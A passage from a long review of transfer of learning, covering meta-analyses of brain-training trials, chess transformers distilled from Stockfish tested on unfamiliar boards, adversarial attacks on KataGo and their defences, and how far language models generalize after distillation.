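Most training experiments are too small to settle anything alone. They typically have about 20 people in each group, whereas an experimenter would need about 175 to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers therefore combine experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages their effects and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The usual measure is:

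g = (gain of the trained group − gain of the control group) ÷ standard deviation of scores before training

The formula for g also includes a small correction for sample size. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, if the trained group gains 6 points and the control group gains 3, g is 3/15, or 0.2.

The results of individual studies vary a lot by chance, which makes it easy to see patterns that aren't there. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, borrow an example from a textbook on meta-analysis. A computer generated the results of thirty imaginary studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, using a single true correlation of 0.33 and about 40 people per study, and assigned the sizes of the organisations at random. The correlations still ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, nineteen of them were significant, and the link seemed stronger in large organisations.

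The same thing can happen with whole meta-analyses. One on music lessons may find a larger average than one on video games only because it included different experiments. A second-order meta-analysis, which is a meta-analysis of meta-analyses, tests for this:

1. The researchers choose meta-analyses that have no experiments in common, and calculate the average effect in each.
2. They combine these averages into a grand mean.
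3. They calculate how much the averages should differ by chance, given the number and precision of the experiments behind them.
4. They compare this with how much the averages actually differ. Only variation beyond chance is a reason to think that some programmes work better than others.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues did this in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), with 332 samples and 21,968 people. For working memory training, they counted other memory tasks as near transfer and tests of abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed as far transfer. They then added far-transfer results for video games, music, chess and exergames, which combine mental and physical exercise. The table gives the grand means in standard deviations.

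| Type of transfer | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, working memory training | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far, working memory training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Far, all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

One way to correct for publication bias, the shortage of published small studies with weak results, is to plot each study's effect against its standard error, fit a line, and read off the effect where the standard error is zero.

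The ten averages for far transfer had a variance of 0.0013, less than the 0.0024 or so expected from chance alone, so there was no sign that any programme worked better than the others. For near transfer, the averages varied about four times as much as chance would explain, and typically developing children gained the most.

The final estimate of zero depends on choices that Sala and his colleagues admit are partly arbitrary. When the main test for bias found no clear evidence of an effect, they generally chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. But this matters little, because the active-control studies averaged only 0.04 before any correction. A conventional meta-analysis of the same 134 samples gives 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07, the upper end of which would be about one point on an IQ test. Taatgen's theory, in which small content-free steps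 carry over between subjects, allows for some far transfer, but these results suggest that people get very little of it from such training.

Two narrower analyses had similar results. One, *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019), covered 50 studies of a commercial working memory training programme, with 637 effect sizes. It found small to medium gains on memory tasks and almost none in attention, intelligence, language or mathematics. The memory gains were smaller on tasks less directly related to the training.

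*Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) combined 41 studies of 2,375 children. Average far transfer was 0.001 in the studies with active controls. The children gained about 0.47 on memory tasks that closely resembled the training and 0.26 on other memory tasks, the gradual decline that Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. The three analyses aren't independent, though, because Sala and Gobet worked on all of them and some experiments probably appear in more than one.

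Even the gains in memory may come from learning tricks that work on several similar tests, rather than from a larger working memory. Sala and his colleagues prefer this explanation, because a larger working memory should also have helped with reasoning and schoolwork.

### Chess and music lessons

In the 2019 analysis, children who had chess lessons gained 0.13 standard deviations more than control groups on tests of other abilities. The average was 0.05 in studies with active controls, but there were only three, so the evidence on chess is limited. Music lessons had a larger effect overall, 0.19, but the effect was only 0.03 in the 18 samples with active controls.

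Sala and Gobet later repeated the music analysis with more studies and again found almost no effect with active controls. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed their data and found that some of the comparisons were unfair, because the control group had practised hearing and manipulating the sounds of words and both groups were then tested on that skill. The music pupils needed far transfer to do well, while the control group needed only near transfer. If the two groups improved equally in such a study, music lessons may have helped as much as direct training.

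Bigand and Tillmann rightly removed the 21 most unbalanced comparisons, and the average effect of music lessons was then about 0.2 and statistically significant. But this average combines studies with active and passive controls, so some of the effect may still reflect expectations or extra attention from teachers. The effect of music lessons on other abilities is probably small, and it is less settled than the effect of n-back training.

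### The case for continuing

A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues also found a positive average effect of n-back training on fluid intelligence, of 0.24, but a later reanalysis found that the effect disappeared in studies with active controls. In 2020 Au and colleagues replied that the type of control group makes no meaningful difference in this field. Gobet and Sala object that Au and colleagues counted some experiments more than once and mixed near with far transfer. The mixing matters because Gobet and Sala's own analyses also find little or no placebo effect on near transfer, so combining the two could hide a placebo effect on far transfer.

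Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control. Gobet and Sala report that one laboratory, in Padua, found unusually large benefits for older adults in nearly all of its studies, but often had the control group fill in questionnaires about their lives. People are unlikely to expect filling in a questionnaire to improve their mental abilities.

The average effects of existing programmes on far transfer differ no more than chance would predict. This counts against the argument, made by a group of 48 researchers in 2019, that each programme is different and should be judged separately. Their argument is still reasonable in principle, and a new programme could work.

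Another argument is that training helps only some people. In 2011 Jaeggi and colleagues found no average gain in reasoning among children who had trained their working memory. But when they split the children by how much they had improved at the exercise, the half that had improved more also did better on the reasoning test. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* describes the same split in another group of children and reports no significant difference between the halves.

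Gobet and Sala point out that such gains can be correlated without any transfer. For example, a child who happens to be alert on the last day may do well at both the exercise and the reasoning test. They also argue that if the average effect is zero, training can help some people only by harming others, which is implausible. The second argument is weaker, because no set of experiments can show that an average is exactly zero. If one person in ten gained 0.5 standard deviations and nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations, which is consistent with the data. To show that training helps some people, researchers would have to say in advance who will benefit and then test those people against an active control group.

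More training might help, but longer programmes have not done noticeably better so far. Souders, Boot and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults*, gave people 30 sessions of 45 minutes and saw a hint of transfer only on the task most like the training. Hardy, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training*, argue that many trials were too small or too short, or used only a few exercises. Several of these researchers worked for the company behind Lumosity, a brain-training product, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

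In a 2025 trial, *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 healthy older adults spent three months on either a commercial brain-training app or an active control. Compared with the control group, the app's users improved on every task they had trained on but on none of the others. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.1, but it should have had a fair chance of detecting the large benefits that early reports described. Years of practice might still have a larger effect than months. Sala and his colleagues note that schooling has a modest but fairly consistent effect on general ability.

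### Twenty years after the ACTIVE trial

The most interesting recent evidence for far transfer comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to up to ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to an untrained control group. *Alzheimer's disease prevention* describes benefits to the ability each group trained, along with less decline in daily activities after ten years. However, participants assessed their own daily activities, and the control group had no reason to expect any benefit.

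The speed exercise flashed an object in the middle of a screen, and the person had to identify it. The flashes became shorter, and later the person also had to locate a second object near the edge. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports that after ten years, people who did this training had a 29 percent lower risk of dementia than the control group, although the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

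Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, then followed 2,021 of the participants through their medical insurance records. None of the three kinds of training had a significant effect on dementia diagnosis overall. But some people had received booster sessions about one and three years after the start. In the speed group, those with boosters had a 25 percent lower rate of diagnosis than the control group, while those without boosters had almost exactly the same rate as the controls. According to MedLink, 105 of the 264 people with speed training and boosters were diagnosed (40 percent), compared with 239 of the 491 people in the control group (49 percent).

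The result is hard to dismiss because the trial was large and the diagnoses came from doctors who had nothing to do with it, but there are several reasons for caution. Only people who had completed at least eight sessions could get boosters, and people who turn up reliably may be healthier than the average member of the control group. A fairer comparison is between eligible speed-trained people who were randomly assigned to boosters and those who were not. The boosted group's rate of diagnosis was 19 percent lower, with a confidence interval that just reaches no difference. The researchers also tested several groups, and their preregistered plan did not mention boosters. They call this an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial's design from the start.

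In a trial of cognitive speed training funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), people who trained only for the first weeks got no measurable protection against dementia. In NIH's press release, *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), the agency's director nevertheless credits "simple brain training, done for just weeks".

If the effect is real, it is far transfer, since spotting objects on a screen has little in common with avoiding a dementia diagnosis. It would still not show that the training raised general ability, because nobody knows the mechanism and the training might have delayed the disease or its diagnosis in some other way. Before these results, Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) wrote in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday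 functioning. Two of them also worked on the 2026 study. The case against a general gain in intelligence from n-back training is now strong, but a new trial of speed training with boosters and an active control group still seems worth its cost.

### General ability and the reach of a skill

Sala and his colleagues draw too broad a conclusion when they call the lack of generalization of trained skills "an invariant of human cognition". Their own analysis found near transfer, and they acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the people and programmes they examined.

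The experiments also don't test whether people can solve new problems within the subject they studied. Gobet and Sala's example of far transfer is studying algebra to improve at Chinese. A student who has learned algebra well can solve thousands of equations she has never seen, even if her Chinese hasn't improved. An experimenter who tested only her Chinese would find no transfer and learn nothing about how well she solves new equations.

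The claim that expertise is narrow therefore combines two claims. One is that practice doesn't strengthen general abilities, which the training trials support well. The other is that a skill doesn't extend far beyond the practised cases even within its own field, and the far-transfer results provide almost no evidence for or against this. This second claim is more relevant to a distilled model. People who train one on questions about transit systems care more about whether it can handle a new city than whether it gets better at chess.

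Near transfer from working memory training doesn't settle the second claim either. Twenty half-hour sessions of n-back provide ten hours of practice at a task that requires almost no knowledge. A doctor or chess master has learned thousands of facts, patterns and methods, and many of them can apply even when the case as a whole is new. A better test would train people for a long time in a field with plenty to learn, then compare their performance on unfamiliar cases from that field with that of people who had practised on those cases directly.

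## Do networks trained to imitate search keep their skill in unfamiliar games?

Chess allows a fairly direct test of whether a skill extends to unfamiliar cases in its own field. A conventional chess program chooses moves by search, working through possible continuations and comparing where they lead. Researchers can record its choices in millions of positions and train a neural network to give the same answers immediately. This is distillation, with the search program in place of the amplified overseer. Correct answers to new questions are also easy to get in chess, unlike in transit planning, because the program can search a strange position as easily as a normal one.

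### How much of the search a network learns

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, score every legal move in each position. This produced 15 billion scores, which would take a single processor nearly 24 years to compute. They published the data as ChessBench and trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the scores. In a game, a trained network plays the move with the best predicted score, without working through the opponent's replies.

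The table compares their largest network, which has 270 million parameters, with Stockfish. It also includes AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, whose networks learned through a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. The Elo ratings come from a single tournament.

| System | Elo, network alone | Elo, with search | Puzzles solved, network alone (%) | Puzzles solved, with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, and Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 95.4 | 99.8 |
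| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 82.0 | 95.6 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 95.9 | 99.6 |

In all three cases search adds 400 to 500 rating points, so the network alone would score less than a tenth of the game points against the search. The ChessBench network still reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have memorised the puzzles, because fewer than 1.5 percent of their starting positions were in its training data. But the puzzles came from ordinary games, so solving them is near transfer.

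Because it works without search, the network may also switch between plans when several moves all look like certain wins, and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the network's five best options all scored above 99 percent, so the network's results depend slightly on the program it imitates.

The choice of training positions mattered a great deal. In smaller experiments, a network trained on every distinct position equally often solved 83 percent of the puzzles. When Ruoss and colleagues instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, which favours common openings, the network solved only 50 percent. They think the first network did better because its training positions were more varied.

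Learning more than the final answer also helped. A network trained only on Stockfish's best move in each position solved 66 percent of the puzzles. It did worse partly because each position has one best move but about 30 scores to learn from. With equal numbers of examples, this network was still about 250 Elo points weaker than the one trained on scores.

Ruoss and colleagues also tried their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, on Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Its Lichess rating, mostly from games against other programs, fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539. The pieces move as usual and the aim is still checkmate, so the fall suggests that much of the network's skill depended on familiar positions. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different sets of opponents.

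### Boards left out of the training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested unfamiliar positions more systematically. They started with about 528 million ChessBench positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. They removed every board on which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards arise in real games only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, and they made up 0.43 percent of the data.

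They then trained a network with 270 million parameters on the rest. It takes a description of the board as input and picks one of 1,968 moves, and it can pick an illegal one. The table shows how it did on about 1,000 boards of each kind, compared with a newer version of Stockfish.

| Test boards | Legal moves (%) | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice (%) | Agreement with one of its top ten (%) |
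|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Unusual puzzles, with boards of the removed kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Boards with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The network rarely broke the rules. Only about 30 of the 1,968 moves are legal in a typical position, so it could not have scored 97 percent by luck. On the unusual puzzles it made four illegal moves, all involving a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its king from check. It handled the other 338 puzzles with pinned pieces correctly.

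One likely reason is that the rules come in small units. A queen moves in the same way whether there is one on the board or three, so what the network learned about one queen applies to the others. The best move depends on combinations of many pieces, which change when the board does. This fits the text-editor research, which suggested that small units of skill transfer more widely than large ones. But Mészáros and colleagues tested only the network's behavior, so their results don't show whether it stores knowledge in such units.

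The figures for agreement with Stockfish are harder to interpret, because some positions have more good moves than others. Lichess chooses puzzles with only one good move, so a network that finds a good move will usually agree with Stockfish. But a player with three queens may have a dozen ways to win, and a network that picks a slightly slower one counts as disagreeing. The drop from 56 percent on ordinary boards to 30 percent on boards with extra pieces may therefore exaggerate how much worse the network's moves are.

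Mészáros and colleagues could add a control by training an identical network on all the ChessBench positions, including those they removed, and testing it on the same boards. If it also agreed with Stockfish only 30 percent of the time on boards with extra pieces, unfamiliarity would not be the cause of the low agreement. Without this comparison, we can't calculate percent transfer from the study.

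The network fails more clearly on the boards full of knights and rooks, where White has two to four rooks and up to fifteen knights against a lone king. It almost always moved these pieces legally, but it matched Stockfish's first choice only 2.0 percent of the time and one of its top ten 13.8 percent of the time. Random legal moves would do about as well. By a rough count, a board with three rooks and nine knights allows about 65 legal moves, so choosing at random would give about 1.5 and 15 percent. White is so far ahead, though, that many of the network's moves probably still win.

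On the Chess960 starting positions, the network seems to have relied on habit. On 695 of the 959 boards, it moved the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares, both standard first moves in normal chess. Stockfish chose one of these moves on only 267 boards and varied its first move much more. The network's repetition resembles the Einstellung effect in chess experts, described earlier, but it may have done little harm, since many first moves are reasonable.

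### Whole games under changed conditions

Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments of standard chess, Chess960 and Horde against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Ordinary Stockfish can't play by these rules, so the Horde opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a related program for chess variants. The network played 500 games in each tournament, and its score counts a draw as half a win.

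| Game | Network's place among six players | Score (%) | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61 | +88 |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36 | −110 |
| Horde | 6th | 15 | −350 |

Relative Elo compares players only within one tournament, where the average is zero by design. The 198-point difference between the first two rows shows that the network did worse in Chess960 relative to the same five opponents, but it doesn't measure how much worse the network played. If every player had weakened by the same amount, no rating would have changed. The opponents choose each move by search, so they depend less on having seen similar positions before.

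In each Chess960 game, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides. The network took over after much of the opening and still did worse, so the effect of the shuffled starting position must last beyond the first few moves.

In Horde, the network made legal moves 96 percent of the time, but won only 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but according to its table of results, 76 is the total for both colours.) As Black, it had to pursue a goal that wasn't in its training. It still won some games, presumably because capturing material is usually good in normal chess too.

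This network is also fairly weak at normal chess. It ranked between levels 2 and 3 of Stockfish's 20 levels, and earlier research puts level 2 at roughly 1,570 to 1,720 Elo. The ChessBench network of the same size is much stronger, probably because it learned scores for every move and trained on about 16 times as many examples. A network that imitated Stockfish better might have kept more of its strength in Chess960, so the size of the loss may not apply to other imitating networks.

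On Lichess, the network's drop in skill in Chess960 almost disappeared. It was rated 1,550 in very fast standard games, ahead of 48.5 percent of players, and 1,571 in Chess960, ahead of 42.9 percent. In Horde it was rated 1,178, ahead of only 8.4 percent. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces weakens their play too.

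That is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Each of the first two is based on only 100 games, and Mészáros and colleagues could not choose the opponents. In standard chess, 14 percent of the games were against people and the opponents' average rating was 1,572. In Chess960, 57 percent were against people and the average rating was 2,041. The network also receives only the current board, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It drew 41 percent of its standard games but only 14 percent of its Chess960 games. If some of those draws were from winning positions, its standard rating is too low and the comparison understates the loss.

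A later version of the study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, is more cautious. The 2025 title emphasised compositionality, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. The newer abstract still describes the network's grasp of the rules as robust, but its strategic reasoning as "more limited", which seems the fairer summary.

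Another way to control for differences between positions is to keep the position and change the rules. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* tests two language models this way, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys pieces on neighbouring squares. The models' moves lowered their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under standard rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Sometimes a model correctly worked out why a move was bad under atomic rules, then played it anyway.

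The researchers selected positions in which habits from standard chess conflict with the atomic rules, and the effect did not appear without this selection. The result therefore applies where old habits mislead, and an average unfamiliar position may cause much less trouble. Unlike the imitating networks, these models could reason before answering, but they still followed old habits, so reasoning doesn't always correct a habit.

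### How far the comparison with chess masters goes

The network's agreement with Stockfish nearly vanishes on boards full of knights and rooks, which somewhat resembles the masters' poor recall of random boards. In both cases, knowledge of common patterns helps little when those patterns are missing.

But the human experiments tested memory, while the network receives the whole board as input and only has to choose a move. The network also performs the same amount of computation on every board, so it is more like a master who has to play the first move that comes to mind. A fair comparison would test masters under that condition on the same boards, which the human studies in this field did not do. They also had no reason to measure whether masters still knew how the pieces move, which is the skill the network kept best.

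### Go positions chosen to defeat a program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for situations that would defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo plays far better than any person, and its network learns by imitating the program's own search, as AlphaGo Zero's did. The unusual chess boards, by contrast, were not selected for the network's poor play on them.

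Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first won by exploiting the scoring rules, because KataGo without search would pass too early and let the attacker end the game while ahead on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this, so Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected program.

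This time the attacker found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 percent of games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players.

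The attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned its trick by studying its games, then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo's weakness therefore involves a kind of shape that people can recognise and reproduce, not just one peculiar sequence of moves.

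### Search and further training as cures

More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Search has limited power here because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the search has to look as far as the capture to correct the error. In the chess experiments, by contrast, Stockfish could supply good moves on boards that the imitating network misjudged. When KataGo's search also misjudges a ring, a network that imitates the search learns the same mistake.

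*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three other defences by training a new attacker against each defended program. The table shows the results when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Extra training from positions with rings | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 |
| A different type of network | 78 |

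KataGo's developer had introduced the extra training in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from hand-written positions with rings. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won again with slightly different rings. The developer added some of these new positions to KataGo's practice. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version.

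In the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker to beat the program and the program to beat the attacker. The final version of the program beat every attacker it had trained against, but not the attacker trained next. They also trained a separate attacker with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but 4 percent when the program examined 4,096. This defence made attacks harder and increased the computing power they required, but did not prevent them.

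The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might fail to detect that a large ring is connected. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a transformer instead, which reached the level of top professionals but had the same weakness. When it examined 512 positions per move, it lost 2.5 percent of games even to the original attacker, which had never played against it.

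Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, though they did not test this directly. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots, so training gives neither side much incentive to try a ring. They also think a program could become fully resistant by training on a large enough variety of attacks, since defending against any one fixed attack took little compute.

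The extra training transferred narrowly. Practice with some rings did not reliably help KataGo with others, although the rings look much alike to people and even a novice can learn to defend against them. Researchers judging the tasks' similarity by human standards would have called this near transfer and expected it to work.

These defeats show how badly KataGo can play when someone searches for its weaknesses. But it remains superhuman in normal games, most of which soon reach positions nobody has seen before, so the defeats don't show that its skill usually disappears in new positions. The chess results are a better guide to how an imitating network copes with unfamiliar positions that weren't chosen to defeat it.

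Shin Jin-seo's well-known victory over KataGo in 2026 has little bearing on this weakness. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won by two games to one in July (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). In the second game, he planned to protect his lead with solid play.

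The weakness seems to have survived. In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players and making chaotic moves. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports him saying that this works even after giving the program nine stones. His description matches the attack that Wang and colleagues found, but the article doesn't say which versions people have beaten or how often, so his claim is weaker evidence than the 2024 experiments.

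## How far do language models generalize from the answers they are trained on?

The chess networks that imitated Stockfish learned everything from their practice positions, whereas developers pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text before distillation starts. Pretraining produces a base model, which they then fine-tune by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. If a distilled language model gives good advice about a city that never came up in its fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have transferred to that city, or the model may have learned enough about the city in pretraining.

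Experiments on pretrained models are the better guide to distillation in practice, since nobody would train a transit adviser from scratch. But they are harder to interpret than the chess experiments, because researchers rarely know which tasks a model had already been trained on.

### Answering without the steps

Language models usually do better on hard questions if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Researchers can then discard the reasoning and fine-tune the same model to give the final answer straight after the question. This resembles the distillation step in amplification, except that the answers come from the model's own slow reasoning instead of an amplified overseer.

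In experiments with Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, the outcome depended on the task. One task was to join the last letters of several words. The model got 30 percent right when it answered directly and 44.5 percent when it first rephrased the question. After training on answers it had produced by rephrasing, it got 98 percent right when answering directly. The researchers had asked each question eight times and kept only majority answers for training. This filtering helped, but a model trained on unfiltered answers still got 87.5 percent right, so most of the gain seems to have come from practice at the task itself. The same approach worked poorly on grade-school maths problems. Only 57 percent of the maths training answers were correct, but the unfiltered answers in the letter task were probably no better, so wrong training answers are unlikely to be the whole reason.

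Another of these tasks looks more like amplification. The model had to judge which of two replies to a user was better. The slow method listed criteria such as relevance and accuracy, scored the replies on each one and averaged the scores. The distilled model gave its verdict at once, and it agreed with human experts more often than the slow method did on a benchmark it had not trained on. On coding questions, agreement was 62 percent before training, 71 percent with the slow method and 74 percent after distillation. The skill therefore carried over to new questions, although the task was still to compare two replies.

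Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied which tasks allow this, using problems simple enough to control completely. A typical problem works like a clock with n hours. The model receives a starting hour and up to 25 numbers, and has to give the hand's final position after it moves forward by each number in turn. Small transformers failed to learn this from questions and final answers alone, but learned it easily from solutions that gave the position after every move. The researchers then removed the written steps from the training examples one at a time, until the models gave the final position immediately.

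Many of these models reached perfect accuracy on new sequences of the usual kind, of which there were far too many to memorise. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested sequences drawn to bias their totals. Models that wrote out every step did almost as well on these as on ordinary sequences, but models that answered immediately were much less likely to succeed. In two runs that the researchers plotted, accuracy on the unusual sequences fell progressively as the steps were removed. This is the closest parallel so far to a human skill that narrows as it becomes automatic, because the task stayed the same and only the steps were removed. The researchers' explanation is that a model writing out the steps only ever adds two numbers, while a model that answers immediately has to combine more of them and may learn a method that works only for typical sequences.

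Clocks with a prime number of hours were the hardest to learn in this way. Those with 11 or 13 hours were harder than those with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that other clocks are easier because the network can track smaller clocks in parallel and combine their positions. The position on a 12-hour clock, for example, follows from the positions on a 3-hour clock and a 4-hour clock. This can't be the whole explanation, because a 16-hour clock can't be broken into smaller clocks in this way and was still easier than a 13-hour clock.

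The loss on unusual inputs isn't inevitable. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can learn, by the same gradual removal of steps, to tell at once whether a hidden subset of its input bits contains an odd number of ones, and to do so correctly for every possible input. However, the proof fixes in advance the part of the network that does the arithmetic, and they think the models in their experiments fail to learn this part properly. They also trained a model on a mixture of long and short solutions, and it resembled the experienced driver in that it could either answer at once or write out the steps.

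Some procedures are hard to distil even when the training examples include the steps. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes attempts to teach models cryptarithms, puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden code by trying possibilities and backing out of dead ends. The models learned to predict the training solutions almost perfectly but solved only 1 to 7 percent of new puzzles. They apparently copied the form of a search without keeping track of what they had already tried. An amplified overseer may also work by trial and error, such as by rejecting several transit plans before settling on one. Answers found this way may be among the hardest to distil.

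*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models are often less accurate when they answer without writing out their reasoning steps, partly because they rely on shortcuts. Most of this research used fairly small models, so larger ones may do better.

### Training in one field and testing in others

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by letting the distilled model write out its reasoning too. They still need to know how training in one field affects a model's skill in others.

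*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compares two copies of the base model Qwen3-14B trained on the same maths problems. One copy learned to reproduce a larger model's worked solutions, which is a form of distillation. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The table gives some of both copies' scores in percent.

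| Test | Base model | After worked solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

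Both copies improved greatly at maths and also improved at science and planning. But the copy that imitated worked solutions became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning did not get worse on any of these tests.

Some of the scores probably reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. HaluEval questions normally have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. A model that scores 2.3 percent has almost certainly stopped answering in the form the test expects. The base model's low score on planning may have a similar cause, in which case maths practice helped with planning less than the table shows.

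Huan and colleagues conclude that developers should rethink their reliance on distilled solutions. Later work attributes more of the problem to the choice of teacher and the training settings. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) trains models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and tests them on larger numbers than those in the practice games. Models that had imitated worked solutions did as well as their teacher on the larger numbers if the student network could represent what the teacher did. Models whose teacher the student network could not fully represent did much worse, and they lost more than 2 points on a test of general knowledge, while the other models lost half a point or less.

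This result raises a concern about amplification. An amplified overseer uses many copies of a model to produce one answer, so a single fast model may be unable to represent such a teacher.

Training settings also affect how much a model forgets. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed one setting at a time while distilling larger models into smaller ones. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, had the clearest effect on forgetting. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) cites research in which training on long worked solutions improved reasoning in other fields, though the result depended on the quality of the data, the length of training and the ability of the base model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how far the benefits of reinforcement learning transfer as "actively debated".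 Huan and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that distillation can damage other skills, but weak evidence that it generally does.

### A student that practises on its own answers

A student that imitates finished solutions never learns what to do after a mistake of its own. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer. At each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next word, and training reduces the total difference:

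loss = Σ D(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities), summed over the words of the student's answer

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

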